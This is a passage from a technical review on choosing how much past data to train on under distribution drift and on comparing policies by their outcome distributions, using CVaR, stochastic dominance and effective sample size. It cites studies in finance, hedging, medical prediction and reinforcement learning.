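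Their method fits a forecast to each candidate window and tests it against every shorter window. To test a 500-day window against a 250-day one, it scores both forecasts on the last 250 days. The 250-day forecast has the best possible score because it was fitted to those days. If the 500-day forecast scores much worse, the older data have probably made it a poorer fit to current conditions, and the method rejects the 500-day window. The method uses the longest window that passes all its tests.

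Li and colleagues set the threshold for "much worse" with the bootstrap, a way of estimating noise by resampling. They draw 250 days at random from the last 250, with replacement, refit the forecast to this sample and score it on the original days. They repeat this many times (1,000 in their study of the S&P 500) and take the 90th percentile of the loss in score as the threshold. For market data they draw blocks of consecutive days, because volatile days tend to cluster.

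In large samples, when nothing has changed, one such test wrongly rejects a long window about 10% of the time. The procedure applies many tests to each window, so in calm periods it may well choose shorter windows than it should. Li and colleagues give no error rate for the whole procedure.

They tested it on daily losses of the S&P 500 from December 2006 to October 2025. The table gives the average joint score for value at risk and expected shortfall, where lower is better. The older adaptive method compares windows in the same way but sets its threshold with a formula.

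| Period | Bootstrap method | Older adaptive method | 250 days | 500 days | 750 days | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.264 | 2.315 | 2.357 | 2.412 | 2.417 | 2.445 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.251 | 3.185 | 3.663 | 3.832 | 4.041 | 4.178 |
| COVID-19 | 4.050 | 3.875 | 4.175 | 4.106 | 4.222 | 4.141 |
| 2025 US tariffs | 2.312 | 2.386 | 2.389 | 2.404 | 2.302 | 2.329 |

Over the whole period, the bootstrap method scored about 4% better than the best fixed window. It did worse than the older adaptive method in the financial crisis and during COVID-19, and slightly worse than the 750-day window in the tariff episode. In simulations with abrupt breaks, it had the lowest forecast loss of all the methods. When the mean wandered randomly instead, a fixed 250-day window did slightly better. These are forecasts of risk, and the study did not test trading on them.

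### Giving old records less weight

A record in a window counts fully until the day it drops out, whereas weights can reduce its influence gradually. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to train policies for hedging options. A bank that has sold an option may owe the buyer money if the share price rises, and the policy trades the share to offset that risk.

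Each historical price path gets a weight w, and the weights sum to one. Two quantities describe the trade-off. The effective sample size,

N_eff = 1/Σw²,

measures how much data the weighted set is worth. It equals N for N equally weighted paths and falls as the weights become more concentrated. The accumulated drift is

D_p = (Σ w aᵖ)^(1/p),

where a is a path's age, counted as the number of steps from that path to the next period, and p is a number above 1 that determines how heavily great age counts. If the distribution of price paths moves by at most r per step, the bias from old data is at most r × D_p.

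With four paths of ages 1 to 4 and p = 2, equal weights give an effective sample size of 4 and an accumulated drift of 2.7. Weights of 0.38, 0.32, 0.22 and 0.08, from newest to oldest, reduce the effective sample size to 3.3 and the accumulated drift to 2.2. Whether the lower drift justifies the smaller effective sample size depends on r.

To settle it, Schneider and colleagues choose a distance ε and look for weights that make it as likely as possible, according to their bound, that the next period's distribution lies within ε of the weighted history. This means maximising

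N_eff × (ε − r × D_p)^(2p),

counting the bracket as zero if it is negative. They cite a proof that some optimal set of weights has the form w = c₁ − c₂aᵖ, cut off at zero, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The weights in the example have this form. They fall slowly at first and then faster, and beyond some age they are zero, so this scheme also drops the oldest data. The faster the drift, the more weight goes to recent paths.

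Schneider and colleagues tested the weights in a simulated market whose price trend and long-run volatility changed steadily over eight blocks of paths. They trained the policies on the first five blocks and used the sixth to choose settings. Weighting lowered the CVaR of the hedging loss from 7.95 to 7.74 in the seventh block and from 8.99 to 8.71 in the eighth. These gains of about 3% are between one and two standard deviations of the results across five training runs. With adversarial training, which exposes the policy to deliberately worsened markets, weighting made a difference of less than 1%. The test also favoured weighting, because the simulated market drifted steadily, much as the theory assumes.

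*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead models the shifts as random and derives weights that range from pooling all data, through exponentially down-weighting older data, to using only the latest data.

Both windows and weights can waste data when the process follows a clear trend. If demand rises by one loaf every day, even last week's average is too low, and a method that looks for a stretch of constant demand will use very few days. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing a window by applying a wavelet transform, which rewrites the series as a sum of simple patterns at different time scales. They shrink each pattern's coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, so that small ones, which are probably noise, become zero. They then rebuild the series and take its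 last value as the estimate. For step-shaped wavelets, the simplest kind, they prove an error bound like that of the best adaptive windows. Smoother wavelets can represent a trend with few coefficients and did better in their experiments, though there is no general proof that they always do at least as well. A shop could get a similar benefit by including a trend in its demand model, since older days would then help to estimate the slope.

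The best training history also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, trained a model every month from January 2025 to October 2026 to rank up to 1,000 US shares by their returns over the next 5 to 120 minutes. Twelve versions used 6, 12 or 24 months of selected data, with different rules for selecting the months and for validation. For forecasts of 5 to 15 minutes, the best version used six months and favoured recent ones. For 60 and 120 minutes, the best versions picked months without regard to age. An equal average of all twelve versions beat each of them at 15, 20 and 25 minutes, so a forecaster may not need to pick one history.

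The differences between versions are hard to interpret because the versions with more data also covered a longer period. The correlations between predicted and actual rankings were all low and unstable. For the twelve-model average at five minutes, the correlation was 3.7% in the first half of 2025, 0.3% in the second half and 1.0% in 2026. With twelve versions and eight horizons, some of the winners may have won by luck.

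### Recent or complete history in medical prediction

In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) compared models trained on a sliding window of the last four periods with models trained on all past data. The periods were months for the two COVID-19 datasets and years for the rest. To separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its age, they also trained models on a random sample of the full history, equal in size to the sliding window. They scored each model by how well it ranked patients by risk, both in its last training period and in every later one. The models are predictors, and most of the comparisons use logistic regression.

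| Dataset | Records | Sliding window compared with full history |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer registry, 5-year survival | 462,023 | Similar at first, clearly worse 8 to 22 years after training |
| Lung cancer registry, 5-year survival | 457,695 | Similar at first, clearly worse 8 to 22 years after training |
| Colon cancer registry, 5-year survival | 254,112 | Little difference |
| National COVID-19 data (CDC), deaths | 941,140 | Better at every age of the model |
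| COVID-19 data from southwestern Pennsylvania, deaths | 35,293 | Worse |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV), deaths | 53,050 | Equal or slightly better in the last training period, worse afterwards |
| Liver transplant candidates, deaths | 143,709 | Equal or slightly better in the last training period, worse afterwards |
| Chest X-rays, 14 labels | 376,204 | Equal or slightly better in the last training period, worse afterwards |

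In the Pennsylvania, intensive care, transplant and X-ray data, a small random sample of the full history did about as well as the sliding window, so the advantage of the full history there probably came from its size. In the national COVID-19 data, the small sample did about as well as the full history, because with so many records and few input variables, extra data no longer helped. The sliding window beat both because its data were more recent.

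In the breast and lung cancer data, the small sample of full history also beat the sliding window 8 to 22 years after training, which suggests that the variety of the old records helped. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to a set of codes for the extent of the disease, which the lung cancer registry introduced in 1988 and dropped in 2003. Models trained only on recent years relied on these codes, and their performance fell sharply when the codes disappeared. Models that had also trained on patients from before 1988 had learned to predict without the codes, so records that would usually be considered out of date became useful again after 2003.

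For a regularly retrained policy, the score one period after training is the closest to a walk-forward test. Results from 8 to 22 years after training matter little, and the score in the last training period comes from other patients in a period already covered by the training data. One period after training, the full history already did better than the sliding window in the intensive care, transplant and X-ray data, while the two still did equally well in the breast and lung cancer data. However, the cancer training data for a given year include patients diagnosed in that year, whose five-year survival could not have been known until five years later, so a real sliding window would have had to use data five years older.

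Later medical studies also disagree about old data. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* tested training sets of 1 to 24 months and found that performance improved up to about 12 months and then barely changed. In *Optimizing temporal windows for wearable-augmented post-discharge risk prediction*, which predicts readmission partly from patients' step counts, performance declined once the training window exceeded 90 days. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports on Hong Kong models that were each trained on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017 and used to predict deaths in 2018. The 2013 model did best, scoring 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the 2017 model (0.878) and even the ten-year-old 2008 model (0.852) scored only slightly lower.

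In a synthetic experiment in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), models trained on all past data were competitive when the training and validation data both came from before a simulated shift. Their performance dropped sharply when they were trained on data from before the shift and tested on data from after it. Comparing training windows over a period without a shift will therefore tend to favour long windows and can hide the risk of using all past data.

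### The Window Dilemma

A company could keep all its data until a drift detector raises an alarm, then discard it and start again, instead of fixing a window in advance. Most detectors compare two stretches of data and raise an alarm if the two differ enough. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is ill-posed.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe the data-generating process directly, only samples from it. To test whether the process changed between two dates, a detector has to compare records from around each date. If the process keeps changing, each set of records mixes different conditions, so neither set describes its date exactly. Someone also has to choose where one period ends and the next begins, and the result can depend on that choice. Real data have no labels showing when the process changed, so nobody can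 check whether an alarm was correct. Better predictions after an alarm don't prove it was right, because retraining on recent data often helps even after a false alarm.

In their example, the mean of a variable rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that splits this stretch in half compares two samples whose averages are about 5 apart, although the start and the end differ by 10. The averages stay about 5 apart wherever the split is, because a later split estimates the mean at the end more accurately but the mean at the start less accurately.

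The argument is convincing against a detector that gives only a yes or no. Under slow drift the process is always changing, so "yes" is always correct and doesn't help the user decide which data to keep. But the data may still contain usable information about change. Li and colleagues prove that if the mean has shifted once and enough data have accumulated since, their method rejects a window that reaches well back before the shift with probability approaching one. The guarantee for the adaptive window of Han and colleagues concerns the error of the estimate, which is what the user cares about, rather than whether drift occurred.

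Small changes that no detector could reliably find are also less of a problem than they seem. By the formula for an abrupt change, old records improve the estimate if the shift is smaller than √(1/n + 1/m) standard deviations. This threshold is also the standard deviation of the difference between the old and new averages when nothing has changed. The shop should therefore generally keep its old data when a shift is too small to stand out from this noise. A shift of one to two times the threshold is more of a problem, because it does some harm and a detector may still miss it.

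Gower-Winter and colleagues support their case with tests on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. These are classification tasks, so the results concern predictors. They compared two standard random forests, retrained at regular intervals on either all past data or only the latest batch, with two forest methods designed for streams, one of which has built-in drift detection. When all four followed the same update schedule, the forest trained on all past data was the most accurate on eight streams and the one trained on the latest batch was the most accurate on the other three.

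This is good evidence that simple retraining can match more elaborate methods, but weaker evidence about window length. The latest batch was often tiny. On the electricity stream, which has 45,312 records, the forest trained on only the last 50 each time beat the forest trained on everything. Gower-Winter and colleagues set the batch sizes to save computing time and did not try windows of intermediate length. They also used default settings for every method.

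Gower-Winter and colleagues also ran a fairer test of detectors, using the same simple classifier (naive Bayes) with and without them. They reset the classifier whenever the detector D3 raised an alarm, in the version of D3 that uses a decision tree to compare the two stretches. This made the classifier more accurate than never resetting it on all 11 streams, and more accurate than resetting it at fixed intervals on seven. The results suggest that the timing of the alarms was sometimes useful, though, as the researchers point out, they don't prove that the alarms marked real changes.

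A shop can choose its window length without first determining whether there is drift. It can replay earlier years with several lengths, compare what the resulting orders would have cost, and then use the length that gave the lowest cost, repeating the comparison as new data arrive.

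## Comparing distributions of outcomes

If the shop picks the window length with the lowest average cost, it treats two policies with the same average as equally good, even if one occasionally makes a ruinous loss. Suppose policy A earns −4, 2, 3, 4 or 5 thousand dollars and policy B earns 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 thousand, each with equal probability. Both earn 2 thousand on average. A usually earns more, but it loses 4 thousand one time in five.

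### Variance, CVaR and other summaries

In the table, X is the outcome, E is an average over outcomes, and F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile. For the drawdown, the five outcomes are the profits of five successive periods.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ = E[X] | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | σ² = E[(X − μ)²] | 10 | 2 |
| Downside variance, target τ = 0 | E[min(X − τ, 0)²] | 3.2 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst fifth (α = 0.2) | (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du | −4 | 0 |
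| Sharpe ratio, safe return r = 0 | (μ − r)/σ | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall of the running total below its earlier peak | 4 | 0 |

B has lower risk on every measure in the table, but each measure can mislead in other cases. Variance treats gains and losses alike. A policy that earns −1, 0, 1, 2 or 8 also has a mean of 2 and a variance of 10, although its one large deviation is a gain. Downside variance avoids this by counting only outcomes below a target. However, it depends on the choice of target, and one large shortfall can count as much as several small ones, since one shortfall of 4 and four shortfalls of 2 both add 16 to the sum of squares.

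CVaR depends only on the tail, so a policy that always earns 0 has the same worst-fifth CVaR as B, though B is clearly better. With few outcomes, the exact formula also matters. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. For continuous distributions, this average equals the integral in the table, but for the worst quarter of A's outcomes, the average is −1 and the integral is −2.8. For costs and losses, where high values are bad, CVaR averages the largest values instead.

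The Sharpe ratio has the same weakness as variance. If B's best outcome rises from 4 to 14 and nothing else changes, no owner is worse off, but B's Sharpe ratio falls from 1.41 to 0.78.

Maximum drawdown is the only measure here that depends on the order of the outcomes. Profits of 3, −2, 3 and −2 give a maximum drawdown of 2. The same profits in the order 3, 3, −2, −2 give 4, a difference that matters to someone who has to survive a run of losses. Extending the record can raise the maximum drawdown but not lower it, and monthly figures can miss a fall and recovery within a month. Chan and colleagues use drawdown to study how performance drops during training, and therefore compare it only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency.

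### First- and second-order dominance

Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions. The next table sorts the outcomes from worst to best and gives the average up to each rank, which is the CVaR at the corresponding level.

| Worst share of outcomes | A's outcome at this rank | B's outcome at this rank | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 2/5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
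| 3/5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 5/5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

X dominates Y at first order if X's distribution function never lies above Y's, that is, if

F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z.

Equivalently, every quantile of X is at least as high as the same quantile of Y. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is higher at four ranks and B is higher at the worst rank. A policy that earned 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 would dominate both.

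A utility function u gives the value of each outcome to a decision-maker, who prefers the policy with the higher average utility E[u(X)]. By a 1969 theorem of Hadar and Russell, X dominates Y at first order exactly when X has at least as high an average utility as Y for every decision-maker who never prefers less to more. Among these decision-makers, an owner who cares only about avoiding losses, with u(x) = min(x, 0), prefers B, while one who values only earnings above 4 prefers A.

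Second-order dominance compares the areas under the distribution functions:

∫₋∞^z F_X(t) dt ≤ ∫₋∞^z F_Y(t) dt for every z.

X dominates Y at second order exactly when X's CVaR is at least as high as Y's at every level, or equivalently, when every risk-averse person finds X at least as good. A person is risk-averse here if an extra dollar is never worth more to them when they have more money. The last two columns of the table show that B dominates A at second order. Checking five levels is enough because the sum of the worst outcomes changes linearly between them. A risk-averse owner can therefore conclude that B is at least as good as A without specifying a utility function.

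Some popular scores contradict these orderings. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) points out that the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is not consistent with second-order dominance. The improved version of B, with a best outcome of 14, dominates the original even at first order, but its mean minus one standard deviation is lower, at −1.1 compared with 0.6. The mean combined with CVaR is consistent, and so is the mean minus the average shortfall below the mean.

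One limitation of dominance is that it doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, so a policy that earns one cent more at every rank dominates. It also compares sorted outcomes rather than outcomes from the same period, so a dominating policy can still do worse than its rival in some test windows. The main criticism is that dominance seldom holds. In *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization*, Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025) call it a tight requirement in practice. They also use orders above the second, which are easier to satisfy but apply to a narrower class of decision-makers.

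### The distance between two distributions

The 1-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

W₁ = ∫ |F_X(z) − F_Y(z)| dz = ∫₀¹ |F_X⁻¹(u) − F_Y⁻¹(u)| du.

When two distributions have the same number of outcomes, the distance between them is the average gap between outcomes of the same rank. For A and B, the gaps are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the distance is 1.6.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two outcome distributions are, but not which is better, so a large value can mean that a policy is much better or much worse. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) make this point in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* about learning from an expert's behaviour, where matching two distributions and ranking one above the other are separate requirements. The distance is suited to measuring how much a policy's outcomes changed from one test window to the next, but not to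 choosing between two policies.

It does limit how much the tails can differ. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train agents to reproduce the distribution of an expert's returns, and they prove that

|CVaR_α(X) − CVaR_α(Y)| ≤ W₁/α.

The CVaRs of X and Y at level α differ by at most W₁/α. Their difference is 1/α times the integral of F_X⁻¹(u) − F_Y⁻¹(u) from 0 to α. Taking the absolute value of the integrand cannot lower the result, and neither can then extending the integral to 1, which gives W₁/α.

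For A and B, the bound is 1.6/0.2 = 8, while the actual difference is 4. The bound can be halved when the means are equal. The gaps in favour of each policy then total W₁/2, so the CVaR difference is at most W₁/(2α). Here that is 4, which equals the actual difference.

Distributions that are close overall can still differ a lot in their tails, because the bound divides the distance by α. With a distance of 0.1, the worst-5% CVaR can differ by as much as 2. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) applies the same kind of bound to the distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from, so the guarantee on a tail's estimated average weakens as the tail gets smaller.

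### Almost-stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, give an extreme example of how strict a requirement dominance is. A gamble pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is one dollar for certain. Nearly everyone would take the gamble, but it doesn't dominate, because its worst outcome is a dollar lower. Someone who placed no value on any dollar after the first would refuse it, and one such person is enough to prevent dominance.

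Their solution is to allow a small violation. X almost dominates Y at first order if the area where F_X lies above F_Y is at most a fraction ε of the total area between the two functions, for some chosen ε below one half. For the million-dollar gamble, this fraction is about one hundred-millionth. Since the favourable area minus the unfavourable area equals the difference in means, the violation ratio can also be written as

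½ × (1 − (μ_X − μ_Y)/W₁).

The ratio for A and B is one half in both directions, so neither almost dominates the other. As ε approaches one half, the rule approaches a comparison of means.

The relaxation can favor a policy that some owners should reject. Policy C, for example, earns −4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. Compared with B, it is 4 lower at the worst rank and 4 higher at the other four, so the violation ratio is 0.2. Leshno and Levy prove that a policy that almost-dominates another at ε is at least as good for everyone who values no extra dollar more than 1/ε − 1 times as much as any other. For ε = 0.2 that factor is 4. An owner who would go bankrupt after a loss might value a dollar below zero ten times as much as a dollar above it, and so falls outside this group. For that owner, C's shortfall in the worst case counts as 40 and its gains in the other four total 16, so the owner should choose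 B.

This can happen even when the loss is large. A policy that loses to B by 40 in one case and beats it by 40 in each of the other four also has a ratio of 0.2. The rule can also exclude common preferences. Logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in finance, fails the condition for every ε if outcomes can come arbitrarily close to zero, because the value of an extra dollar then grows without limit.

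Leshno and Levy acknowledge that the choice of ε is subjective, and suggest experiments to find a value at which, say, 95% of people agree with the rule. They mainly apply the rule to the advice to hold more shares over longer horizons. In their example, the violation ratio of shares against bonds shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows. But they assume that returns are independent and identically distributed across periods, which may not hold in a changing market.

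The 2002 definition of almost second-order stochastic dominance contained an error. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) compares a policy that earns 2 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼ with a rival that earns 1 with probability ¼ and 3 with probability ¾. By the 2002 definition, the policy almost dominates the rival with a ratio of 0.2. The paper constructs a utility function that meets the conditions for ε = 0.2 but gives the rival higher expected utility. The 2002 definition compared areas between the distribution functions, whereas second-order dominance depends on their accumulated areas. Using the accumulated areas throughout repairs the theorem and raises the ratio in this example to 0.375.

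Readers of a benchmark also need to know which ratio it uses. Nitsure and colleagues square the gaps between quantiles before summing them, which gives large gaps more weight. Under their first-order formula, B's violation ratio against A is 4/20 = 0.2 and A's against B is 0.8, so B almost dominates A. Under Leshno and Levy's formula, both ratios are 0.5.

Instead of fixing a threshold, a tester can report the smallest ε at which almost-dominance holds, which *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls the minimum violation ratio. Other relaxations exclude different people. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a second-order rule that excludes extremely risk-averse people. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) instead excludes people who are not risk-averse enough, which seems a better fit for a policy whose losses could bankrupt its owner. *Reference-Based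 Almost Stochastic Dominance Rules with Application in Risk-Averse Optimization* (2015) describes Noyan and Rudolf's proposal to require a higher CVaR only at selected levels. If those levels include the worst fifth, C does not pass against B.

### Episodes, test windows and training runs

All these measures apply to any list of numbers, and a retrained policy produces several kinds of list. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a day of bread sales or the hedging of one option. Each test window contains many episodes and can also have several policies, one for each random seed. A's five outcomes would mean something different depending on whether they came from five episodes, five windows or five seeds.

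| What the five numbers are | What the −4 means |
|---|---|
| Episodes within one test window | One bad episode in a window that earned 10 in total |
| Totals of five test windows | The policy in use lost money over a whole period |
| Totals of five training runs in the same window | One of five policies trained on the same data lost money |

Chan and colleagues separately measure the variation between training runs and the variation between repeated trials of one trained policy. They also measure swings in performance during training. Their test environments, simulated robots and 60 Atari games, do not change over the years, so their scheme does not include a sequence of test windows. They found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

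The relevant distribution depends on what the owner will deploy. Suppose five training runs earn −4, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the same window. A company that deploys one at random has a one-in-five chance of losing 4, while a company that divides its money equally among all five earns 2 for certain. If the procedure picks a run by its validation score, as in the portfolio study by Sood and colleagues, the tester should score that run. Variation between runs also doesn't show how much results vary between periods. For example, the standard deviations that Schneider and colleagues reported for their hedging policies reflect luck in training, not how the results might change in another market.

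Pooling the episodes from all windows can completely hide a disastrous window. Suppose two trading policies have the same pooled outcomes over 20 test windows of 100 days each. Policy D gains 1 on 95 days of every window and loses 10 on the other five. Policy E gains 1 every day in 19 windows and loses 10 every day in the remaining one.

| | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a gain of 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
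| Days with a loss of 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Average daily result | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% of days | −10 | −10 |
| Total in an ordinary window | 45 | 100 |
| Total in the worst window | 45 | −1,000 |

The pooled distributions are identical, so their Wasserstein distance is zero, and no measure that depends only on the pooled days can distinguish the policies. But D made money in every window, while E lost 1,000 in a single window, which could well have bankrupted its owner. Maximum drawdown would be at least 1,000 for E and at most 100 for D.

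A bad window can be even harder to detect when days are pooled over a longer record. If E had 99 good windows and one bad one, the bad days would make up 1% of the pool, and the CVaR of the worst 5% of days would be only −1.2. The tester should therefore summarise each window and then compare the summaries, keeping training runs separate.

Machine-learning benchmarks often pool results similarly. *SACHI* (2026), a paper on training several agents to cooperate, combines scores from all its test environments and random seeds. Its method's performance curve lies above those of rival methods, and the paper concludes that anyone who prefers higher scores would prefer its method. This follows only for someone who faces an environment drawn at random from the same collection. Suppose method X scores 2 in one environment and 3 in another, while method Y scores 2.5 and 1. X's pooled scores dominate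 Y's, but someone who works only in the first environment would do better with Y. Similarly, a company deploying a policy next year faces a single period that is not drawn at random from past periods.

### Distributions that an agent predicts

An observed outcome distribution consists of outcomes that occurred, if only in a replay, whereas agents in distributional reinforcement learning learn to predict the distribution of total future reward after each possible action. Users can take the CVaR of each predicted distribution to choose a safer action.

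Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, audited such predictions in three simplified Atari games. The audit covered 33 training runs of three well-known algorithms, QR-DQN, C51 and IQN. For the two actions with the highest predicted means in each game state, Prasad computed

W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|,

which is zero exactly when one predicted distribution dominates the other at first order. A positive value means that the agent predicts a trade-off between the actions. For policies A and B, for example, it would be 1.6. Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of the state, played 2,000 futures for each action, and compared the actual trade-off with the predicted one.

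Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the futures refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and algorithm. None of the predictions in the 1,617 audited states could be confirmed. Shuffling QR-DQN's predictions among states gave about the same refutation rate (81%) as leaving them in place (79%). In some Breakout states the player had already lost the ball and all 2,000 futures were identical, but the agent still predicted a trade-off.

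Prasad also built a small game with real trade-offs, in which the agent chooses between a certain reward and a gamble with the same mean. There the audit confirmed 97% of QR-DQN's predictions, so both the algorithm and the audit work in at least some settings. The arcade games apparently contained few real trade-offs large enough to detect, so the audit mainly shows that the agents raise false alarms. It provides less evidence on whether they would miss real risks in a game with many.

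The effect on decisions was mixed. Prasad examined the states with the largest predicted trade-offs where the actions' true CVaRs clearly differed. In Breakout, choosing the action with the higher CVaR predicted by QR-DQN gave the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the one with the higher predicted mean. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Averaging several agents, training them to maximise CVaR and rescaling the predictions did not solve the problem. In the arcade games, rescaling reduced the number of refuted predictions only by shrinking the largest predicted trade-offs until they were negligible.

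Early versions of Prasad's audit had two flaws that could also affect other tests of policies by simulation. The first version copied the game's random-number generator along with its state, so every simulated future was the same. The second ran 200 futures and accepted any measured trade-off above 0.05. It confirmed two thirds of the predictions, all wrongly, because even two samples from the same distribution differ. In one high-variance state, the apparent trade-off between two such samples exceeded 0.22 in 5% of cases. This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it would be about 4.5 times as large with ten outcomes instead of 200. Anyone comparing outcome distributions by their Wasserstein distance therefore needs to know how large the distance would be by chance.

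A historical replay cannot repeat this audit, because each date in the past had only one future. Testers can still score predicted distributions against what happened, on average over many dates. A common score is the quantile loss. If q is the forecast of the p-quantile and y is the actual value, the loss is

p × max(0, y − q) + (1 − p) × max(0, q − y).

If the bread shop loses $3 per missing loaf and $1 per unsold one, and orders its forecast of the 0.75 quantile, its daily cost is exactly four times the forecast's quantile loss at p = 0.75. If it rounds orders up to full trays, or scores its forecasts at the median, the forecast with the better score may not give the lower cost. The average quantile loss also doesn't show how costs are spread over good and bad days, so the shop still needs the distribution of its actual costs.

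### The case for a single score

Dominance often does not determine which policy to choose, and with several candidates it can leave most pairs unranked. Nitsure and colleagues note that a single threshold for almost-dominance is hard to set for many candidates, so they rank language models by each model's average violation ratio against all the others. This gives a complete ranking, but the order of two candidates can depend on which others are included.

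A single score can be a poor measure. In their tests, the model Flan-T5 ranked close to last by the dominance-based methods but sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats another but not by how much. Mean win rate would also favor policy A over B if the two had their worst results in the same window, their second-worst in the same window and so on, because A would win four windows out of five.

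Simple scores such as the mean also have a statistical advantage, because the mean uses every outcome while a tail average uses only a few. With ten test windows, the worst-fifth CVaR is the average of the two worst outcomes, and the worst-5% CVaR is just the worst outcome. Even in large samples from a normal distribution, the estimated worst-5% CVaR has a standard error about 2.5 times that of the mean, so estimating it equally precisely takes about six times as many independent outcomes. Financial returns usually have heavier tails, which makes CVaR even harder to estimate.

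In some circumstances, the mean alone may be the right score. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that for any finite set of gambles there is an independent background risk, possibly very large, that makes everyone who prefers more to less rank the gambles by their means. A large bank running a small trading policy might be close to this situation. But the background risk has to be independent of the policy's outcomes, and in a crash the bank's other investments would probably lose money when the policy does.

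None of this makes the tail unimportant to an owner who could go bankrupt. A reasonable compromise is a weighted average,

(1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR,

with the weight λ and the tail fraction fixed before anyone sees the results. This score ranks every pair of policies and never contradicts second-order dominance. With the worst-fifth CVaR, B beats A for every positive λ. Between B and C, which has a mean of 4.4 but can lose 4, the score favours C if λ is below 0.375 and B if it is above. Publishing the result of every test window alongside the score would let an owner with less money to lose apply a higher λ.

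## How much evidence a sequence of test windows contains

Ten years of daily trading produce about 2,500 results, but these may contain much less information than 2,500 independent trials. Results on neighbouring days tend to be similar, a single shock can affect every market at once, and the ten years may cover only two or three regimes.

### Dependent days, shared shocks and few regimes

If n daily results are independent and have standard deviation σ, the variance of their average is σ²/n. If they are correlated, the variance over a long record is approximately

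(σ²/n) × [1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)],

where ρₖ is the correlation between results k days apart. In the simplest model of dependence, this correlation is ρ after one day, ρ² after two days and so on, and the bracket equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would estimate the mean equally well:

n_eff = n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

With an autocorrelation of 0.3, 250 days count as about 135 independent days (250 × 0.7/1.3). With an autocorrelation of 0.8, they count as about 28.

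The effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. Daily share returns are almost uncorrelated, so 250 days are worth nearly 250 independent observations for estimating the mean. But volatile days cluster, so the same 250 days are worth fewer independent observations for estimating the variance or the CVaR.

Even uncorrelated returns may be too noisy to estimate the mean precisely. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. For independent returns, the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A policy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore needs about 16 years to reach 2, and recording its returns hourly instead of daily would not reduce that time.

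Adding markets adds less evidence if the same shocks affect all of them. If every pair of N markets has correlation r, their average is as precise as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent markets. For example, the average of four markets with a correlation of 0.5 is as precise as that of 1.6 independent markets.

The number of regimes can matter more than either. Suppose a new ordering policy saves the bread shop a different average amount in each regime, with a standard deviation of $1 between regimes, and daily savings also vary by $6 around that average. After two regimes of 365 days each, the standard error of the average saving is

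√(1²/2 + 6²/730) = $0.74.

Doubling the length of both regimes lowers it only to $0.72. If the original 730 days had covered eight regimes, it would have been $0.42. This calculation also assumes that regimes resemble random draws from a common population, which is optimistic if the next regime is unlike the earlier ones.

### Fourteen windows from six months

In *AlphaQuanter*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to trade shares in Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The test period was the 122 trading days from January to June 2025. To check that the results did not come from a lucky choice of period, they also scored the policy over three-month windows, each starting seven days after the previous one. The policy's annualised return averaged 52% over these windows, compared with 23% for buying and holding the shares.

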